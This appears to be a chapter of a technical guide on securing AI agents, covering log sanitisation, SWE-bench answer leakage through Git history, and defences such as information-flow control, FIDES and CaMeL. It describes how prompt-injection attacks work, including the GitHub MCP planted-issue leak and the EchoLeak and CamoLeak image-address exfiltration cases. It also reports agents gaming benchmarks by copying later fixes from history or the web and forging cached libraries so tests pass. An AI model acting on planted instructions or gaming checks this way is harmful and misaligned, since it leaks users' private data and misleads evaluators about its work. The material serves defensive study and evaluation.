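Provenance is information about where a piece of text came from. A log contains some provenance because it stores each value in a named field, and an engineer can list the fields that outsiders fill in. A connector that joins all the values into one block of text discards this information.

Manivannan and Alharthi recommend dividing the evidence into fields that the cloud provider generates and fields that the client supplies. Before the model reads client-supplied text, a program should shorten it, mark where it begins and ends, and escape it. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning, so that a client can't put a closing tag inside a value and make the rest of the value look like the text that follows. The program that groups events into sessions should use only the provider's fields.

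Their prototype follows only the advice about grouping. It fully reconstructed nine of ten staged intrusions in four to five minutes each, but they consider the missing protections necessary before real use. The ten cases don't show how the agent would handle hostile file names.

Labels alone give limited protection because the model has to follow them, and in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment it often didn't. Protection is more dependable when an ordinary program acts on the text's provenance. Under the tainted-session rule described earlier, for instance, the program that carries out tool calls could refuse to install a package once the model has read an outsider's text.

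### Sanitizing telemetry

Sanitizing means removing or replacing dangerous content before the model reads it. A keyword filter has the same weakness as the SQL blocklists described earlier, and natural language offers far more ways to phrase an attack than SQL does.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attack on agents that diagnose and repair faults. It sends a system requests that cause errors, so that the attacker's text enters the telemetry. The text gives a plausible but false explanation of the fault, which leads the agent to make a harmful "repair". The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the system.

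Their defence, AIOpsShield, relies on telemetry having a regular structure and on most diagnoses depending little on user-supplied text. It can sanitize that text without recognising every malicious phrase. In their experiments, it reliably blocked the attacks without reducing the agent's normal performance.

That trade may be worse for other faults. If a payment form crashes whenever a name contains an apostrophe, an engineer needs to know about the apostrophe. A program could instead pass on a description of the value, such as its length and character types. Security logs are harder, because the text an intruder sent is often the main evidence. A fixed detection program can examine the original text and give the model its finding, much as *EviRCA* extracts evidence from telemetry before a model reasons about it.

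### Checking against independent sources

An agent can check a claim in a log against a source that the outsider can't write to. Suppose an outsider writes in an error report that the payments service failed because of an outdated package, and recommends a replacement. The company's deployment records show which package versions the service runs and when they last changed. If nothing changed on the night of the failure, the explanation becomes less likely. The official registry can confirm that the recommended package exists, but not that it is safe.

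Logs that agree may share a single source, since one request can leave the same planted text in the web server's log, the application's log and Sentry. An outsider can also submit thousands of fake reports and make a fault look widespread. Deployment records are better evidence because only the company's own staff and systems write to them.

Some real faults are recorded in only one place. A crash in a visitor's browser, for example, may appear only in Sentry, so a lack of confirmation doesn't prove that the report is false. When the agent can't confirm a report, it should present it as unconfirmed and take no action that depends on it.

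For security logs, Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support a benign verdict, so that a program can check whether an outsider wrote those fields. They also advise against letting a model recommend inaction unless a program can verify the evidence, and they would treat its output on serious alerts as advice. An organisation could apply this by keeping its existing detection rules and letting the model explain an alert but not close it.

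### Separating the reader from anything that acts

The strongest protection against an attack like Tenet's is to split the work between a model that reads the error reports and an agent that can run commands. The model has no tools and can only fill in a form with the affected service, the type of error and the time it began. A program rejects any service or error type that isn't on a prepared list. The agent receives the form but not the reports, so a planted command can't reach it, because the form has no field that could hold one.

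A planted message can still make the reader choose the wrong entry, as the fixed-answer results show. The second agent might then spend an hour on the wrong service or overlook a real attack. Either is less harmful than running a stranger's program with a developer's credentials.

A short form also leaves out details that a coding agent needs, such as the file and line where an error occurred. The program between the two models can pass these on after checking that the file exists in the company's code and that the line number is plausible. It should withhold the free-text error message, or let the coding agent see it only in a session where it has no tool for running commands.

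When developers find this too restrictive, they can let one agent read the reports and propose a change, and have something else decide whether to apply it. Bilal and colleagues similarly distinguish proposing a change from executing it, and call for checks the agent can't bypass. The agent could test its proposal in a sandbox with no credentials or internet access. A person should then review any new package as well as the changed code, because in Tenet's attack the harm came from a package.

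### Removing secrets and personal data

Logs also contain information that the agent doesn't need. A program may print a password while reporting a failed connection, or record a web address that includes a login token. Redpanda warns that its Sentry connector's output may contain personal data. The connector leaves out Sentry's records of the user and the request, but the tags it forwards can identify a user, and its information about recent code changes includes the authors' names and email addresses.

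Redaction has to remove sensitive details, such as passwords, before the model reads the log, because the model may repeat them even when instructed not to. The best place to redact them is in the program that writes the log, since they then never reach the log store or its backups. A connector can redact older logs and catch some of what that program missed.

Suppose the payments service produced this line:

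```text
03:14 payments ERROR timeout user=ana@example.com
ip=203.0.113.8 key=EXAMPLE-KEY browser="(212 characters)"
```

The connector could return:

```text
03:14 payments ERROR timeout user=[person-1]
ip=[address-4] key=[credential] browser=[outside text]
```

The agent can still see what failed and when. If the connector always replaces an address with the same placeholder, the agent can also notice that one address caused 400 of the night's errors. The connector stores the list of placeholders and their real values where the agent can't read it, and an engineer with permission can look up `address-4`.

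Redaction is easiest when a value has its own field or a recognisable format, like that of email addresses and many keys. It is less reliable for a customer's name in the middle of an error message, or for a password that looks like an ordinary word. Allowing only named fields is safer than searching all the text for secrets, though it discards more evidence.

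## Codebases: test repositories whose history contained the answers

An agent that finds an error in a log usually needs to read the source code to find the cause. Most codebases are Git repositories, which hold earlier versions of the files alongside the current one. In 2025, users of SWE-bench, a popular test of coding agents, found that its repositories also held later versions. An agent with only read access could look in them to see how developers had fixed the bugs it was supposed to fix.

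### What a Git repository holds

Git is a program that records successive versions of a set of files. Each version is called a commit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that a commit points to a snapshot of the whole repository and records its author, a message, and the identifiers of its parents, the commits it was based on. A reader can follow the parents back from the newest commit to recover every earlier version and see who changed each line.

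Branches and tags are names that point to commits. A branch moves forward as developers add commits, while a tag usually stays on one commit, such as the one for a release. Git also keeps a reflog, a local record of the commits each name has pointed to.

When a developer checks out an old commit, Git puts the old files in the project folder but keeps the later commits in a hidden subfolder called `.git`. Deleting a branch doesn't delete its commits either. Git's clean-up routine later removes commits that can't be reached from any branch, tag or other reference, but by default it keeps recent ones and any listed in the reflog, Git's record of where branches have pointed. A program that can read `.git` may therefore see thousands of versions of the project, including some that the developers think they deleted.

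### How coding agents receive a codebase

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can run on a developer's own computer. Both can work without changing the code, but they enforce this in different ways.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent runs read-only tools and proposes changes without editing the source files. The mode stops the agent from starting work before the user has seen the plan. Claude Code itself enforces the mode, partly through a second model's judgement. Anthropic says this model, a classifier, approves or denies some tool calls when it is available.

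Outside planning mode, Claude Code can either ask the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, or let the classifier review actions instead. Classifier review has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor since version 2.1.283. Users who want to approve each change themselves have to select manual mode.

Lists of approved commands reduce how often Claude Code asks for permission. If it recognises a shell command as read-only, it runs the command without asking, and users can add their own rules. Anything else goes to the user or the classifier. This protection depends on how accurately Claude Code interprets each command.

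An operating-system sandbox returns an error when any program attempts a forbidden write, so it doesn't have to interpret commands. OpenAI explains that in Codex's `read-only` mode, the agent can inspect files but can't edit them. The default mode lets it write in the project folder and, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, keeps the network off unless the user turns it on. According to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), Codex enforces these limits with Seatbelt on macOS, and on Linux with Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Claude Code offers a similar sandbox for shell commands.

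The sandbox doesn't cover every action. A connector can change data on another company's server without writing to the developer's disk. Codex always asks for approval if a connector labels a tool as destructive, even if it also labels the tool read-only. This is a sensible way to handle contradictory labels, but it still depends on the connector labeling its tools accurately.

An operator can also attach the codebase to a container as a read-only mount, a folder where the operating system blocks all writes. This protects the original whatever the agent's settings, though the agent may still write elsewhere. None of these methods limits which versions the agent can read, since the project folder normally contains `.git`. An exported snapshot limits the agent to one version, because it contains the files from a single commit without `.git`.

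### Reading commands that can write

A list of approved commands has the same weakness as the SQL filters described earlier. Many command-line tools only read by default but have options that save the result to a file or start another program. Git can run a comparison program named in its settings when a user asks only to see the difference between two versions. To decide whether a command is read-only, a checker therefore has to interpret the command's options exactly as the tool will and account for the settings in effect.

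The text-processing tool `sed` normally prints its result, but it can also write files. A parsing error in Claude Code meant that a `sed` command that wrote to a file could pass the read-only check and run without approval. Anthropic fixed the error, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-64755, in version 2.0.31. A sandbox that allowed no writes would have stopped the command even with the faulty parser.

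### How SWE-bench leaked its answers

SWE-bench builds each task from a bug that a project's developers have already fixed. The version most companies reported results on has 500 human-checked tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks. The model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the bug, and has to write a patch. According to Epoch AI, the graders then run tests that failed because of the bug, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

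The easiest way to prepare such a task is to copy the whole repository and reset it to the commit before the fix. This returns the files to their earlier state, but the fix is still in `.git`. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove the later history, but it missed some.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery that the repositories' history contained the answers to an issue that a user named jacobkahn opened on SWE-bench's GitHub page in 2025. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. It found that a later version had fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

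The maintainers replied that the problem affected a tiny fraction of agents' runs, and that only recent models seemed to exploit it. But they had made only a quick search and had no way to check old runs automatically, so their reply is weak evidence about the benchmark's past scores. They also did not say how many tasks were affected.

The benchmark's maintainers repaired it by removing later commits from its container images, and did further cleaning in early 2026. The repair didn't reach copies that people had already downloaded. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain used images from before the repair and found that agents still took fixes from them.

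The repair also missed some programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the image-building code for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python, removed later history only from Python repositories. For the others, it removed the link to the original server but left the later commits in the local copy. Some task descriptions included the number of the pull request (the proposed change on GitHub) that fixed the bug, and agents could use that number to find the right commit.

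### The effect on scores

The best measurements come from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Its images also contained later commits. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the original images and on cleaned copies with identical working files. They also counted the tasks that a model solved after displaying the exact commit containing the fix. Five of the models show the range:

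| Model | Score with original images | Score with cleaned images | Tasks solved after displaying the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | 0.2% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the last two models may not have benefited at all. Opus 4.6 scored nearly three points higher than Opus 4.5 on the original images but three points lower on the cleaned ones. The leak could therefore change which model looked better, even though most models gained little from it.

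The last column undercounts the leak, because a model can learn about a fix without displaying that exact commit. It might read the same change on another branch, or a later commit message that explains it. But a model that displayed the fix might have solved the task anyway.

Instructions also affect scores. Gupta and colleagues told four of Alibaba's Qwen models to consult a file's history before editing it, which is reasonable advice for a human programmer. On the original images, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8% with this advice and 51.4% with its usual instructions. On cleaned images with the usual instructions, it scored 49.7%.

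*Claw-SWE-Bench* compared eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without the repositories' later history, and none scored higher without it. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. Each model attempted the 300 tasks only once in each condition, so the smallest of these drops could be due to chance.

Jain's study blocked access to the web as well as to the repository's history. An auditing model read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Opus 4.8 and concluded that the agent had taken the answer from the web in 57% of them and from the repository's history in 9%. With both sources blocked, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor promotes its own benchmark, built from code that isn't public, but it has little reason to exaggerate a flaw that raised its own model's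 score the most.

Opus 4.8 seems to have looked up answers to many tasks it could have solved without them. Jain counts 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, as retrieved, yet closing both sources lowered its score by only 14 points. Dan and colleagues observed something similar in a model that copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

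The two studies' results for Opus 4.6 differ. Jain found a difference of less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro, while Gupta and colleagues found almost seven from history alone. They ran the model in different agent programs with different prompts, and Jain warns that the size of the gap and the number of attempts to find answers depend on the prompt. Subtracting a standard amount for the leak therefore won't reliably correct an old score.

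### A bug fixed in commit 101

Suppose a project's developers fixed a bug in commit 101, and a tester wants to see whether an agent can fix it starting from commit 100. The project has a single branch. A developer also added a database password to a settings file in commit 30 and deleted it in commit 40. The table shows what each kind of copy of the repository reveals to an agent without internet access.

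| Copy | Files at commit 100 | Fix in commit 101 | Messages of commits 1 to 99 | Deleted password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clone, reset to commit 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clone with history cut after commit 100 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shallow clone of commit 100 alone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exported file tree | Yes | No | No | No |

A full clone copies every commit reachable from the project's branches and tags. Resetting it to an earlier commit changes the files in the folder, but an agent can still list the later commits and read the answer in commit 101, including the developer's explanation. The reflog may also show that the branch once pointed to a later commit.

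A shallow clone copies only a chosen number of recent commits. By default it starts from the newest commit, which already contains the fix, so the tester has to request commit 100 explicitly. The clone keeps the message and author of commit 100, along with the address of the server it was copied from. An agent with internet access could download the missing history from that address.

An agent with the full history of bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages, decided to look for the original fix before editing anything. For tests in which agents repair security flaws, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) recommends a shallow clone, an exported archive or a cleaned history. An exported archive contains only the files, but a readme may still name the project, which is enough for an agent with internet access to find the fix online.

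For this test, removing the history after commit 100 is usually best, because it leaves what a developer would have had at the time. Gupta and colleagues cleaned their copies this way. Superconductor, a vendor of tools for coding agents, does the same by removing every other branch and tag, emptying the reflog and deleting the commits that are then unreachable. Skipping any of these steps can leave the fix in the repository.

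Building a new repository from commit 100 and its ancestors is safer than deleting things from a full clone, because the preparer doesn't have to find every route to the later commits. Either way, the preparer can check the result by looking up commit 101's identifier in Git, which should produce an error. That check misses a copy of the same fix on another branch, since the copy would have a different identifier.

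*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a blunter method, in which testers forbid two common Git commands for viewing history. If an agent's settings can't block them, the testers search the run's record afterwards and count a success as a failure if either command appears. This penalises even an agent that looked only at old commits, and other Git commands can display the same history.

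### Answers outside the history

Once testers clean the history, agents look elsewhere for the answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes agents that searched GitHub for the project and its fix after the company had cleaned the local copies. Dan and colleagues allowed connections only to the model itself. Blocking a list of websites would have left other copies of popular projects within reach. Before the restriction, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 had contacted sites that host code, and 25 had downloaded the project they were supposed to repair.

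Installed software can also reveal that a bug has been fixed. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, using the copy installed in the test environment. The environment had been built after the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The installed program didn't contain the patch in readable form, but its behaviour led the agent to conclude that a fix already existed and to go looking for it.

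Package caches caused a different problem. With the network closed, some agents couldn't download a library they needed, so they edited the cached copy or made a fake version. Their solutions then passed the tests in the agents' own sandboxes. Dan and colleagues caught this by copying only the agent's patch into a fresh container and running the tests there, where the fake libraries didn't exist. A patch could still contain a forgery, so they check for that separately.

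The best current models can still do well on the tests with these precautions in place. With later history removed and the network closed, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark. The revision also corrected many faulty tasks, so this score isn't comparable with those in the earlier table. The correct fixes for these tasks were public before developers trained the models, and a sandbox can't remove what a model memorised in training.

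In November 2026, Gui reported that nearly every model tested still searched the history, caches or installed packages for answers, even in a cleaned, read-only copy of the repository that contained none. Gui chose the 20 tasks because they were hard enough to provoke this, so the result doesn't show how often agents search for answers in ordinary work. Gui attributes the behavior to training in environments that leaked their answers. That would explain why newer models search more often, but Gui tested only finished models, so the experiment can't confirm it.

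### Secrets in old commits

Cleaning a benchmark removes later commits, but the deleted password in the example is in an earlier one. Anyone who can read the full history can recover it, even though it was removed from the files 60 commits ago. An agent searching the history for the source of a bug might come across the password and copy it into a report or try it on the database.

The first repair is to change the database password so that the old one stops working. The developers can then rewrite the history to remove the old password. Each commit's identifier depends on its contents and its parents, so a rewrite changes the identifier of commit 30 and every commit after it. Everyone who works on the project then needs a new copy. Old copies still contain the old password, so rewriting the history without changing the password would leave the database exposed.

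A developer's own computer can hold secrets that never reached the shared repository. If a developer commits a key and undoes the commit before uploading it, the commit usually remains in the local `.git` folder for weeks, because the reflog still refers to it. An agent running on that computer can read the key, even though a fresh clone wouldn't contain it. A scan for secrets before granting access should cover old and abandoned commits as well as the current files.

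### What an agent loses without history

An operator could avoid these problems by giving every agent an exported snapshot without the commit history. However, the reason for a piece of code is often unclear from the code alone. Suppose a payments service waits seven seconds before retrying a failed charge because a bank rejects faster retries, and that reason appears only in the commit message. An agent that can't read the message may think the delay is a mistake and remove it.

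History also helps to find when a fault began. If payments worked in commit 80 and fail in commit 100, a developer can test commit 90, keep halving the range that contains the change, and find the commit that caused the fault in about five tests. With only the files from commit 100, the agent has to find the fault by reading the code.

Jain's results suggest that history contributed little on the benchmark tasks. His stricter setup removed all history, including the commits before the bug, and blocked web access, yet Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point. But benchmark tasks come with a written description of what is wrong, and most can be solved from the current files. History matters much more for explaining an odd delay in an unfamiliar service, because that depends on knowing why someone added it.

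In everyday work there is usually no later commit with the answer, so the main reason to withhold history is the secrets in it. An operator who has scanned the repository and replaced any exposed credentials can give the agent the full history of the main branch on a read-only mount, with no network access. If nobody has done the scan, the operator can start with an exported snapshot and have a developer supply specific commit messages when the agent asks for them. This is slower, but the developer can check each message before the agent reads it.

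## Private repositories: an assistant that could read them and publish elsewhere

An agent on a read-only mount can't change the code it reads, but many coding assistants work on several repositories at once and can publish to some of them. In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed that a stranger could use such an assistant to copy information from a user's private repositories into a public one. GitHub's connector has a read-only mode that would have blocked this attack, but two other assistants could leak private data just by displaying an answer.

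### A planted issue in a public repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. The user had connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP connector. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers planted an instruction in such an issue.

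The user then asked the assistant, which ran Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The assistant read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

| Step | Permission needed | What the agent's context contains afterwards |
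|---|---|---|
| Read the public repository's issues | Read, public repository | The user's request and the stranger's instruction |
| Read the private repositories | Read, private repositories | The same, plus private information |
| Open a pull request | Write, public repository | No change, but the private information is now public |

The user held all three permissions, and the agent had them too because the connector works on the user's account, as Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. GitHub's permissions therefore allowed every request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which specific actions anyone has authorised. Bell and LaPadula's "no write down" rule would have forbidden the pull request, but GitHub's permissions don't depend on where the text in a pull request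 came from.

The connector carried out permitted requests, and the harm came from the order in which the agent made them. Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in the connector, but more accurately explains that the connector's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem alone.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have refused the pull request. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead. The researchers give no figure for this, or for how often the attack succeeds. The demonstration proves that the attack is possible, but one conversation with a 2025 model can't show how likely it is to work on a current assistant.

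Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells a product that can enforce this. Its example rule blocks a tool call if an earlier call in the session used a different repository. Under this rule, the agent in the demonstration would have read the planted issue but could not then have opened a private repository. The rule also blocks harmless work, such as copying a function between two public projects. It covers only GitHub's tools, so an agent that had read a single private repository could still email the contents.

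### What read-only mode closes

GitHub hosts the connector as a remote service and also offers it as a program that users run themselves. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, users of the remote service turn on read-only mode with the `X-MCP-Readonly` header or an address ending in `/readonly`. Users of the local program turn it on with the `--read-only` flag or the `GITHUB_READ_ONLY` environment variable. GitHub recommends the mode for "safe exploration".

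In read-only mode, the agent would have had no GitHub tool for opening a pull request. It would still have read the planted issue and could still have searched the private repositories, because both need only read access. The private information would then have been in the agent's context, and the agent might have had other ways to send it out.

One way for the assistant to publish what it reads is through another tool, since a read-only setting in GitHub's connector doesn't affect connectors for email or web pages. The setting doesn't affect the command line either, where a coding agent may be able to publish code using the developer's own login. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) presents the mode as an option for people who want to use the connector without granting it write permission. To make sure the connector can't write, the user should also give it a credential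 without write rights.

The application that displays the agent's answer can also send information out. If the answer includes an image stored on another website, the application usually requests the image from that site without the user clicking anything. The request contains the image's full address, in which the model may have written private text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists loading an image, and even offering a link for the user to click, among the ways to pass stolen data to an attacker.

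### EchoLeak and CamoLeak

Two flaws from 2025 show that this risk exists in large companies' products. Aim Security found one of them, EchoLeak, and disclosed it in June. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Copilot could retrieve an outsider's email along with confidential files, and an instruction in the email could make Copilot put confidential text into an image address.

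Microsoft had tried to prevent this with a detector for planted instructions, a filter for external links and a list of sites from which images could load. Each had a gap. The filter missed one way of writing a link, and a service on the approved list would forward requests to other sites. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

In October, Legit Security disclosed CamoLeak, a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website. The assistant read pull request text that GitHub hides from human readers, and it had the same access permissions as the user. It could therefore read a stranger's instruction and the user's private code in the same conversation.

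GitHub loads outside images through its proxy, Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. This stops a model from leaking private text by putting it in a new image address. But an outsider could obtain signed addresses for a set of images in advance, and the order in which the chat requested them could then reveal private text. GitHub fixed this by stopping Copilot Chat from displaying images.

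Neither assistant had to change a file or send a message to leak private information. A read-only credential would not have prevented the leak, because the information left through what the assistants displayed. CamoLeak also shows the limits of approving addresses one by one. As in Lampson's covert channels, the message is carried by a pattern of permitted actions that are each harmless on their own.

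Willison notes that companies usually fix such flaws promptly by closing the route through which data can leave, as GitHub did. This is a sound fix for one product, but it can't protect users who assemble their own assistant from several connectors, because no single company controls all the routes.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An assistant with access to private data can leak it if the assistant also reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". GitHub's connector had all three, and removing any one would have prevented the leak. Users can check for these conditions without predicting what an attacker will write.

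Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable check. An agent may also change properties during a session. For instance, it can start by browsing the web without private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

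Both rules assume that nobody can reliably detect planted instructions. *New prompt injection papers* (2025), also by Willison, describes an October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that gives good evidence for this. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules) with attacks that adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12.

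The table applies both rules to the cases here and to some variations.

| Arrangement | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | Present | Broken | Private data becomes public |
| EchoLeak and CamoLeak | Present, if displaying an image counts as communication | Broken, on the same condition | Private data leaves through the display |
| Read-only GitHub connector, no other tools, no images or links | Absent | Kept | A planted issue makes the answer false |
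| Agent without private data that reads strangers' issues and can change a public project | Absent | Kept | A planted issue leads to harmful code in the project |
| Agent that reads only colleagues' emails and can reply | Absent | Kept | It tells one colleague what another sent in confidence |

Both rules classify the three real cases correctly, but only if the person applying them counts images as a way to communicate externally. A developer who looked at Copilot Chat's list of tools could easily have concluded that it couldn't communicate externally. The developer has to examine the application around the model as well as the model's tools.

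*New prompt injection papers* praises Meta's rule for covering harmful changes as well as data theft. But in a later addition, Willison pointed out that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted inputs and the power to change things as safe, even though that combination can cause harm without private data. The fourth row is an example. An exception for that pair would correct the rule, but the rule would lose the simplicity that makes it useful. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

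In the last row, the leak happens without an attack, because the agent lacks information about who may learn what. A rule based only on the agent's abilities can't catch this, because the same agent with the same tools may leak a secret in one reply and not in the next.

### Two labels and a check

Information-flow control allows or blocks each action based on the history of the data involved. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published about a year after the GitHub demonstration, describes three steps: labeling the data, passing the labels on to anything derived from it, and checking the labels before each tool call.

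Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or private. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted, and anything derived from a private source is private. With the symbol ⊔ for combining labels:

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

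The software that runs the agent keeps one label for the whole context, since nobody can tell which parts of the text influenced the model's next request. That label would have changed in the GitHub demonstration, because Microsoft treats content from public repositories as untrusted and from private ones as trusted.

| Event | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
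| The user asks about open issues | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the planted issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads a private file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The agent requests a public pull request | None | The check refuses the request |

An ordinary program makes the check, so the planted text can't override it. An agent whose context is both untrusted and private may not post anything where the public can read it. The agent may still post about the issues if it hasn't read a private file. Its context ends up with the same label whether it reads the issues or the private file first.

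Suppose the user asks the agent to copy installation instructions from a private repository to the public one, and the agent reads nothing else. Its context is private but trusted, so the rule allows the pull request. Security researchers call this principle robust declassification, which means that private information may become public only when no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. The rule protects against strangers but does not guard against an unwise request from the user or a misinterpretation by the model.

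A stricter version replaces "private" with a list of people who may read the data. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has sent a question about them. Alex and Priya may read the preview, while Alex and Marco may read the question. Only people on both lists may read a reply based on both emails:

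{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, he would have been on both lists and the agent could have sent it without approval. The trifecta and the Rule of Two both treat these two cases the same way.

The check has to cover every action that can send data out, including some that only read. Microsoft suggests using MCP's annotations as a starting point. Clients could always allow a tool if it is marked as read-only and doesn't contact the outside world. If a read-only tool does contact the outside world, for example to fetch web pages, clients could allow it only when everything the agent sends to it is public. Images and links to unapproved sites count as public channels. These rules cover read-only tools that can send data out, which `readOnlyHint` alone doesn't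 identify, although a dishonest or careless connector could still supply false annotations.

### FIDES

The drawback of the basic version is that once an agent has read one stranger's message, its context stays untrusted for the rest of the session. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to keep the context trusted for longer.

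When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data under a variable name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. For example, it can forward three emails to a colleague by fetching them and then sending a message containing `#read_emails_0`. An instruction planted in one of the emails reaches the colleague, but it can't affect which tools the agent calls.

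Some tasks depend on what the hidden text contains. FIDES lets the main model send a question about a variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. If the main model needs to see the answer to decide what to do next, it can require the quarantined model to reply only with "true" or "false". The answer still comes from untrusted text, but one bit can't carry an instruction, so a policy can accept it.

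With GitHub issues, this would let an agent check whether an issue reports a crash and label it "bug" if so. A stranger could get an issue mislabeled but couldn't send the agent to a private repository.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack (company messaging) applications and 36 attacks meant to divert the agent. The table gives their results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers found the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The other columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

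| Design | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without FIDES. Hiding the data in variables wasn't enough, because the model could choose to open them.

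FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both used checks, the comparison its creators emphasise. Someone deciding whether to protect an existing agent would compare the first and last rows, where the average completion rate over the four applications fell from about 84% to 50%.

Better models narrow the gap between FIDES and the basic agent. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES without checks came within 6.3% of the basic agent, and with checks on both, FIDES was 16% ahead. GPT-4o often failed because it confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. Other failures were intended, such as refusing to follow a file's instruction to make a payment.

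The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but an operator has no such list for real data. An attacker can still distort a summary, because the quarantined model reads the planted text. FIDES also tracks only the data itself, so somebody who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about private data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would rule out almost any public action after the agent reads private data.

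### CaMeL and agents that call other agents

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) makes the separation stricter. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes the whole plan as a Python program before either model reads any untrusted data. A quarantined model with no access to tools processes that data. The software running the program records where each value came from and checks the security policy before each tool call. CaMeL and FIDES both build on the Dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model calls tools and another reads untrusted data.

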